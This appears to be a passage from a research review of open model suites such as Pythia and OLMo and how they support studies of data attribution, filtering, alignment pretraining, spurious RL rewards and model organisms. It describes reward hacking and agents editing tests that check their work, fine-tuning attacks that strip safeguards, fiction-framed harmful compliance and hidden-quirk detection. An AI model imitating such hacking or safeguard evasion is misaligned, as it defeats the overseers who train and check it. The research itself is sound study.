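Liu and colleagues considered such calculations intractable for trillions of tokens. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead used a sample of the training data to study which parts support social reasoning in Olmo 3 7B, meaning its ability to interpret people's feelings, beliefs and intentions. Scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so they averaged them by category.

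Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that Matlin's team sampled about 5.7 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Dolma 3, less than half a percent, from 576 categories of topic and format. Literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads had an unusually strong influence on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning. Tests of scientific reasoning and of knowledge, including knowledge of social science, depended more on technical documentation and science writing.

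The team then tested the estimates by making Olmo 3 "unlearn" the literature documents ranked most influential. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random literature documents. This supports the ranking, since the random documents control for the damage that unlearning does by itself. But unlearning alters a finished model, and the result may differ from training a model without those documents.

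Outside groups have also traced unwanted behaviour to the data used in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) represented both these pairs and a set of test prompts as differences in the model's internal activity, then looked for pairs whose differences pointed in the same direction as the prompts' differences. Using this method, they found a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 that they call distractor-triggered compliance, and they confirmed its source by retraining on modified data.

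The interpretability company Goodfire did similar work on Olmo 3, according to Ai2 (2026). Preference training had made the model more capable but more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not, then tested changes to the data. Its method also found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour nobody would have thought to test for.

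Other attempts have been less successful. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post, tests four families of methods, including variants of Goodfire's, on data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. The experimenters removed the examples that each method rated as contributing most to a behaviour, retrained from an OLMo model that had finished mid-training, and compared the result with removing examples at random. For broad behaviours, targeted removal often worked worse than random removal.

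A broad behaviour may depend on so many examples that removing a few makes little difference, whereas Goodfire's harmful pairs shared an obvious fault. Whatever the reason, the post shows why researchers need to train without the examples they suspect, which is the only way to find out whether those examples caused the behaviour.

### Retraining with different pronouns

Biderman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind during pretraining. They resumed training the deduplicated Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from the checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7% of training) before the end. They also loaded the saved optimizer state so that training would continue as before. Each model then trained on the same text as in the original run, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also ran a longer version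 covering the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

The original models were the comparison group. The data order, the settings and almost all of the text were identical, so the change in pronouns is the most likely explanation for any consistent difference.

The first of two tests was WinoBias, which measures whether a model connects occupations with gender stereotypes. The researchers adapted it for Pythia by having the model choose between two pronouns. In a sentence where a mover asks a librarian where the books are, for example, the model chooses "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. Retraining lowered the score at every size, and the 6.9B model's score fell from above 0.5 to below it, which means it then chose the anti-stereotypical pronoun more often.

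A model's score can fall without its stereotypes weakening. On a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female occupations, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 and appear unbiased. A shift toward "her" could explain part of the improvement, since the retrained models had just processed billions of tokens with hardly any masculine pronouns. It would not explain the result for the 6.9B model, whose score fell below 0.5, unless the test was unbalanced.

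The second test, CrowS-Pairs, contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often a model assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability. Bias again fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The scores also fluctuated widely during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the bias itself was changing or the test was unreliable.

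They checked for damage with LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Their paper is a little confusing here, because the main text mentions a marginal decrease in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and a decrease would be an improvement. The appendix reports accuracy instead and shows no major drop. General language ability therefore suffered little, at least on this one test.

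The size of the effect is more striking because the interventions came late in training, when each step moved the models' parameters relatively little. By the formula for Pythia's learning rate, it was only about 11% of its peak when the shorter intervention began and about 19% when the longer one did. The experiment can't show whether the effect of the same change early in training would have lasted to the end.

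### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some safety questions require training a new model from scratch. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and undo its safeguards, often within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. The researchers were mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

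Deep Ignorance compares several models with the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, trained on 550 billion tokens of newer web text and other data. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on data from which documents about dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications) had been removed. An automatic filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless.

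The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous expertise, but their other abilities did not measurably decline. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

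A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding another safeguard after pretraining helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering can remove knowledge of an entire scientific field, but has been less successful with narrow scientific topics and with general tendencies such as toxicity. It also cites a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It notes that the reasons are hard to establish from outside because developers often don't report how much data they filtered. With Deep Ignorance, by contrast, anyone can inspect both the filter and the text.

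### Changing how AI is described

Web text contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text will learn to behave the same way when it takes the role of an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four 6.9-billion-parameter models. The unfiltered model started from the corresponding Deep Ignorance model, so it did not need a full pretraining run.

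The researchers removed most discussion of AI from the second model's training text. For the other two models they kept it and added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the text. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they considered a harmful action but chose a better one. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

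| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Questions that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test, because the researchers had generated the documents from the questions in the middle column. In the last column, the positive documents helped almost as much, but the harm from the negative ones disappeared. The experiment therefore supports teaching good behaviour through examples more strongly than it supports the idea that a few more stories about bad AI make a model worse. The filtering result still suggests that ordinary web text has some harmful influence.

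Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Oddly, the model trained with negative documents also did better than the unfiltered one. Perhaps it had learned to represent bad behaviour more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to suppress.

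They also tried adding the documents only near the end of base training, using about a tenth as many. Before post-training, this worked even better than spreading them throughout. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout did slightly better, making 13.2% misaligned choices compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in a short final stage. So developers could get most of the benefit without restarting training.

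Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a larger advantage for starting early. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3. They inserted a short first-person comment into about 10% of the documents, with an imagined assistant responding to the text according to a written set of values. One model trained on these comments throughout, and another trained on the same comments only at the end. Both received the same post-training.

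The model given the comments early in training followed the written values more closely and made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Adding the comments late had little effect on either, but it did make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points with a 1.7B model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points with the 3B model. Since both size and training length changed, it isn't clear which caused the increase.

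The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI systems, while Minder and colleagues gave the model practice in speaking as an AI system. Their post-training also differed. Minder's team designed its post-training to match the comments and found that the benefits shrank when the two didn't match. Tice's team used general-purpose data that focused on different risks, which might have hidden some of the advantage of starting early. A direct test would apply each intervention to the same model, with the same post-training.

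### The cost of a clean comparison

Resuming training from a checkpoint takes little compute compared with training a new model. Biderman and colleagues report that Pythia 6.9B took 33,500 GPU-hours on A100s, so repeating the last 7% would take about 2,300. By the same calculation, all five pronoun experiments together needed roughly 4,600. Each full run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which are considerably faster than A100s.

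As a result, Tice and colleagues could not repeat their runs with different random seeds. Their error bars measure only how much the results varied when they reworded the prompts, so they don't include variation between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise to 51% and the gap between 13.2% and 15.2% are much less certain.

Even a university can afford some smaller interventions. Ai2 describes how a team at KAIST, a Korean university, restarted Olmo from early, middle and late checkpoints and inserted invented information about every 100 steps. They kept the rest of each batch the same, so they could attribute changes in what the model knew to the insertions. This approach suits questions about how a model learns a fact, but is less suited to studying a value or habit that might develop over hundreds of billions of tokens.

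Even an expensive experiment rarely changes only one thing. When Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI, they lost about 9% of the pretraining data and filled the gap by repeating other documents, so the filtered model also trained on less varied text. A filter for biology also removes harmless documents that use the same terms. The pronoun experiment comes close to an ideal comparison, but changing only the pronouns would make some passages inconsistent with the names and nouns around them, such as by calling a king "she".

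Comparisons between existing suites are much worse in this respect, because the Pile and Dolma 3 differ in sources, dates, filtering and proportions all at once.

### When a corpus becomes unavailable

These methods depend on the data remaining available. The Pile includes Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that spread through file-sharing networks. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* (2025) notes that several language models were trained on Books3, which has featured in copyright lawsuits. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, had copies of the Pile taken down, and users began sharing versions without the disputed material.

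A reduced copy is good enough for training a new model but can mislead anyone studying Pythia, because a search for a passage from a novel might find nothing even though Pythia had trained on the whole book. Researchers who use Books3 to measure how much of a book a model can reproduce, as that study did, need the text that rights holders want removed. Their results may matter in court, since how easily someone can extract a book from a model could affect whether the model infringes copyright.

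Other corpora share the Pile's problem. Researchers must apply for access to ROOTS, the multilingual dataset behind the BLOOM models, and Biderman and colleagues noted in 2023 that its creators might not keep all of it available indefinitely. Search tools can add to the pressure to restrict access. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes it easier to find copyrighted text and personal information in Ai2's data.

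Using text with clear permission reduces the legal risk. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text intended as a successor to the Pile. It leaves out most contemporary books and journalism, so models trained on it will know less about what those works contain. Research on Pythia still requires the Pile, because Pythia was trained on it.

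## Open post-training and the case of the spurious rewards

Many of the behaviours that concern safety researchers develop mainly in post-training. A base model does not consistently refuse dangerous requests, so developers teach it to refuse with example answers. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can grow when preference training favours answers that please a judge. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, so it arises mainly in reinforcement learning. Long visible reasoning also comes largely from post-training. Neither Pythia nor Olmicro includes post-trained models, so researchers studying these behaviours need the OLMo line or a similar suite.

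However, post-training builds on what the model has already learned. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards in RLVR, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Alibaba's Qwen models of similar size did not. The same training can therefore have different effects on different base models, and much of the early research on RLVR used only Qwen.

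### Olmo 3's path through post-training

Ai2 turns the Olmo 3 base models into Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Think has three post-training stages, and Ai2 released the data, code and resulting model for each.

In supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model trains on about 2.3 million example answers. Most of the prompts come from other open projects, and stronger open-weight models generated many of the answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated much of the reasoning for maths and code, and DeepSeek R1 generated the answers for chat and safety. About 90,000 examples (4%) concern safety.

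The next stage, preference training, uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For a chosen answer *c* and a rejected answer *r* to the same prompt, the loss is

loss = −log *σ*(*β* × [log(*p*(*c*)/*p*₀(*c*)) − log(*p*(*r*)/*p*₀(*r*))])

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, *β* is a constant, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For Think, Ai2 took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Ettinger and colleagues found that training Olmo to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but training it to prefer those answers over bad ones improved it.

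The last stage is reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs check the answers where they can, and another language model grades the chat. The table shows how the 7B model scored after each stage.

| Olmo 3 Think 7B after | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6 | 77.9 | 65.8 |
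| Preference training | 62.7 | 75.9 | 67.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.6 | 88.2 | 70.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement in following instructions came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded it directly. Safety improved in both of the later stages. A researcher interested in sycophancy could run her own test on the same three models to find out which stage to investigate.

Ai2 started Instruct from Think's supervised fine-tuning stage and then gave it three training stages of its own. Starting there raised Instruct's average score by 3.3 points. Instruct writes no reasoning traces, but a habit in its answers may still come from the reasoning examples used to train Think.

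Using outside models also limits how far researchers can trace a behaviour. They can read every example that Olmo 3 trained on, but the developers of QwQ, R1 and Qwen3 have not published their training data. If Olmo learned an odd behaviour from QwQ's answers, a researcher could find those answers but not learn why QwQ wrote them. The use of QwQ and Qwen3 also makes Olmo 3 Think less independent of Qwen than its separate pretraining suggests.

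Ai2's RL-Zero models skip the first two stages and apply reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model. There are versions for maths, code, instruction following, general chat and a mixture. This approach became a standard way to test reinforcement learning algorithms after DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, and most researchers who adopted it started from a Qwen model.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

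Qwen2.5-Math was a convenient choice for researchers because it was good at maths and anyone could download it. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) cites ten papers that based their conclusions on experiments mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It tests how much the model's improvement depended on the rewards being correct.

They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an advantage:

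*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Shao and colleagues kept the questions and settings constant and changed only the rule for giving rewards. After 300 training steps, they tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored 49.4% before training.

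| Answers that received a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random, with a 50% chance each | 21.4 |
| Answers with a result in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced about three quarters as much improvement as correct rewards. A researcher with a new method for training without answer keys could have tested it on this model, recorded a gain of 20 points and concluded that the method worked.

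The same rewards did much less for other models. Two versions of OLMo 2 7B improved significantly only with correct rewards, and their scores stayed fairly flat with the spurious ones. Llama models also gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods, one using the model's own majority answer as the reward and the other training on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the others.

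The improvement was also much smaller on new questions. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, took place after the training data for all the tested models had been collected. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on it, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On the 2024 competition, random rewards had added 10.2 points. Each year's competition has only 30 questions, so these figures are imprecise, but the difference suggests that the model's familiarity with the older questions mattered.

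### A habit of reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math already had. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote Python code and predicted its output, since it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 35.0%, according to the paper's detailed results (the introduction gives 28.0% for the second figure). With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually rose to 95.6%.

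Shao and colleagues also tested whether code caused the improvement. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 points without any training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. They then withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python. Rewarding the answer format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still helped just as much on MATH-500. Code therefore explains part of the improvement, and they suspect that other behaviors, such as less repetition, explain some of the rest.

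The fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B also used code, in 98% of its answers, but got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of the few without code. Strengthening its tendency to use code would have made it less accurate. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the right format only in answers without Python, its score rose by 8.9 points.

A random reward favours good and bad answers equally, so it is less obvious how it can strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, further rewards have no effect once a token's probability has risen by more than that, but penalties can still lower it. A token with a probability of 5% reaches the limit at 6%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never limits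 its increase. Over many random rewards, this favours what the model was already likely to write.

With clipping disabled, random rewards did not reliably improve performance, though some runs did well by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but made clipping the main explanation in their February 2026 revision.

### Memorised answers, strong models and weak baselines

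A simpler explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

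Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions, which is hard to reconcile with memorisation. However, the model stopped using code when they retold the questions as different stories, so it may have memorised a type of problem and a way to solve it.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation, that random rewards help models that are already strong. A strong model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards encourage fewer of them. The paper argues that clipping is too weak to provide a useful signal, and it reports gains in models other than Qwen. It notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges a possible contamination problem with the MATH dataset. It argues that the questions used in the paper's own training are clean because they come from none of the sources Alibaba lists, but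 outsiders cannot check whether that list is complete.

Some of the improvement may also come from low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform the original when the original is prompted with a few worked examples, which are easy to add. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. Even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its initial score substantially.

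These explanations are compatible, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Settling how much of the effect in Qwen came from leaked questions would require searching its training data, which nobody outside Alibaba can do.

### What the OLMo models contributed

The original study used OLMo 2 mainly as a second model family with different pretraining. The OLMo 2 results showed that the effect was not a general property of RLVR. Results from Llama showed the same thing, and Llama's training data are not public, so this part of the finding did not depend on full openness. A researcher who had used only OLMo 2 would also have wrongly concluded that random rewards hardly ever help.

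The open data mattered in Olmo 3, which shares several authors with *Spurious Rewards*. For RL-Zero, Ai2 collected maths questions from four public sources and removed duplicates, questions that the base model solved in all eight attempts, and any that overlapped with the pretraining or evaluation data. Its matching tool flags a test question if at least half of its eight-token sequences appear in a single training example. About 13,300 questions remained. Ettinger and colleagues then trained the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards, and its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. With correct rewards, its scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that.

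Ettinger and colleagues take the failure of random rewards to improve Olmo 3 as evidence that the test questions had not leaked into its training data. The search of the data is better evidence, although matching exact sequences can miss a reworded question. The random-reward test relies on the assumption that a contaminated model would improve, but a model might have memorised some answers and still lack a habit that random rewards can strengthen.

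Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give another reason for caution. They applied reinforcement learning to OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from throughout base training, using newly generated arithmetic problems whose answers could not have leaked. At 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training data, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%.

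Leaked answers can't explain that result, but it is unstable. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. This instability may be why Shao and colleagues saw little effect in the finished OLMo 2 model. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B, where large gains from random rewards appeared late in mid-training. The lack of improvement in Ai2's test may therefore depend on the checkpoint and the questions as well as on clean data.

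Mao and colleagues also tested the idea that stronger models gain because they write better answers. They saved one set of answers from the last pretraining checkpoint and another from the early mid-training checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set with the same rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained more in both cases, by 4.5 points compared with 0.6 on one set and 13.7 compared with 2.9 on the other. Answer quality therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and something about the model had changed within 5 billion tokens of mid-training.

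The model may have learned only something superficial from random rewards. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step. Accuracy on real questions still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably. Since OLMo 2's mid-training data are public, someone could remove one source at a time to find out which one accounts for the improvement.

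Ettinger and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with two early versions of Olmo 3 that had different mid-training data. The version with too little reasoning material did not learn to write longer answers during reinforcement learning, and did not check its work or go back to correct mistakes. Someone who saw only the final weights might have blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm.

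### Finding the stage where a behaviour arises

Researchers have also used this approach outside maths. Xiao and Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to its preference data, and Goodfire did the same for some of Olmo 3's willingness to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's finding and the rise in Olmo 3 Think's safety score during preference training can both be true, because an average over many safety tests can rise even as one kind of request, such as a dangerous question presented as fiction, succeeds more often.

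*Answering in the User's Variety* examines a possible form of unequal treatment, the tendency of chat models to reply in Standard English whatever dialect the user writes in. It follows ten open model lineages through post-training, including six from the OLMo line. The researchers wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties, including British English, Singlish and African American English. They measured how much a model adapts to its user with a ratio:

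convergence = (dialect in replies to dialect users − dialect in replies to standard users) / (dialect in dialect requests − dialect in standard requests)

A value of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B's value fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training. Reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 0.060. For African American English, the base model's value was only 0.022, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it almost to zero.

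Preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten lineages. This difference could be missed by looking only at the model's replies, because by the end it answered nearly everyone in Standard English. The researchers found the difference by measuring how preference training changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and adjusting for length and for how likely each reply had been beforehand.

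The evidence for this bias is weaker than "all ten" suggests. The researchers chose this analysis after registering their plans, and the registered version found a clear effect in only two lineages. In OLMo 2 32B, the unadjusted result was in the opposite direction. The fall in convergence is easier to trust because it appears directly in the replies. The study needed the models from intermediate stages to link either effect to a training stage, because comparing only the base and final models would have combined the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

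### The model organism lottery

To test a tool for finding hidden behaviours, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. They often make such models, called model organisms, by fine-tuning a finished chat model on examples of some quirk. If a tool detects the quirk, they may hope it would also detect deception in a frontier system. But the quirk may be easy to detect only because they used a quick method to train it in, in which case these models would be another convenience sample.

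*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 model organisms made by seven training methods. The study used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in conversations about the military. The base models were OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B.

Six of the methods added the quirk to a finished model using sample conversations, documents that described the quirk, or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh reran OLMo 2's preference training with a small part of the data altered, so that the model acquired the quirk along with everything else it learned at that stage. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident, and it requires the original preference data.

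A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until each version showed its quirk about equally often. Nearly all versions had rates within 6 percentage points of the rate for the version made by rerunning OLMo's training. The researchers then applied four interpretability tools. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe in words what another model's internal activity represents.

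The results depended heavily on the training method. Quirks added during OLMo's own preference training were the hardest or second hardest to find with the activation oracle and with a tool that amplifies changes in the model's activity. A third tool gave a different result for the preference for Italian food. The ranking of the other training methods often changed with the quirk, the tool or the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier research had found to hide quirks, made them harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

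Distillation made the quirks even harder to detect. The researchers trained new models on the answers of the model organisms, and each student had a different base model from its teacher. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Many companies use distillation, so a tool that works well on ordinary model organisms might miss a behaviour that a commercial model acquired from its teacher.

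Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain these results. Retraining the cake-baking models with the data in two other orders changed the scores little, although that quirk was already hard to find, so the scores had less room to vary. The study is also a limited guide to larger models. A model with 1 billion parameters is probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a fondness for submarines may leave different traces from an attempt to hide something. Szablewski and colleagues changed only the preference stage, and they expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be even harder to find. OLMo 2's open pretraining data would let them test that, at a much higher cost.

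### Short tasks and short training runs

Olmo 3's post-training has little in common with the training of an AI agent that works on a software project for hours. Its reinforcement learning consists mostly of questions that the model answers in a single response. Ai2 also trained the Instruct model on about 228,000 examples of tool use, but allowed at most ten turns in its tests with search tools. Some forms of reward hacking may appear only in longer tasks, where a model can edit the tests that check its work or learn how the scoring program works. Researchers have little opportunity to study how such behaviour develops using Olmo 3's released checkpoints.

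The reinforcement learning runs are also short. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think 32B for 750 steps and later extended the run to 2,300 for Olmo 3.1. Ai2 stopped there because it had no more computing power available, although performance was still improving. All of the 32B model's post-training up to the first release took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, compared with about 47 days for its base training.

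Shao and colleagues see their results with spurious rewards as further evidence that RLVR brings out abilities a model already has instead of teaching new ones, but they limit the claim to the amounts of compute used in open post-training. Ettinger and colleagues found some evidence against it even at that scale. In their RL-Zero maths run, the model became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that it had learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve before. A run of 2,300 steps can't show whether much longer training would teach a model more.

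## How far the suites stand from frontier systems in scale, recipe and data

Open suites have shorter reinforcement learning runs than frontier systems and are trained with much less compute. They also often use a different architecture and different kinds of data. Outsiders can estimate some of these differences fairly well, but others depend on information that companies keep secret.

### Compute, time and cost

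Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. The research institute Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table compares this with four open models, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens and counting all stages of base training. The parameter counts for Pythia and Olmicro exclude embeddings. Marin 535B, which the open lab Open Athena is developing in public, uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so only those count.

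| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 11.3 billion | 300 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 25,000 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 2.5 billion | 5.27 trillion | 8.0 × 10²² | 6,200 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 460 |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 |

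Training Olmicro 2.7B took about four times as much compute as training Pythia 12B, although Olmicro has less than a quarter of the parameters. Both used far less compute than frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, growing from Olmo 3 32B's compute to Grok 4's would take just under four years, and growing from Pythia 12B's would take more than six.

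The Grok 4 figure is very uncertain because Epoch AI based it largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Even if the true figure were half or double the estimate, Grok 4 would still have used between 230 and 910 times as much compute as Olmo 3 32B. The evidence for other closed models is thinner. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, based on comments that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, "speculative".

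In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, nevertheless gives the same fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If growth had continued at that rate after Grok 4, the largest runs would by then have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, almost 4,000 times the compute of Olmo 3 32B. Either growth has slowed, or companies have disclosed too little about their largest runs for anyone to estimate them.

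Marin 535B is the closest of the four to the frontier. It finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, using 768 NVIDIA GB200 processors (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Open Athena calls the run the largest open and live training run in history (2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*). The team documents the whole run on GitHub, including the architecture, the data and the loss it predicted beforehand (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). To experiment on the model as they do on Pythia, researchers also need its weights and intermediate checkpoints.

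The team also trained four smaller models, with 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, to test the recipe before the main run. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese report on the project, says they used about 1% as much compute as the main run. These models resemble a size sweep leading up to a very large model. Hall reports that scaling laws from an earlier Marin suite, Delphi, can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. That difference in scale is bigger than the one between Marin 535B and Grok 4, but the predictions are for models Open Athena builds with its own recipe.

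Ai2 published an unusually detailed account of what Olmo 3 32B cost. Ettinger and colleagues report that it took about 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the first Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. The figure includes several rounds of post-training with different settings and time lost to crashes, but not the research that produced the recipe. Pretraining took about 9.5 days on half the cluster and another 35 days on all of it.

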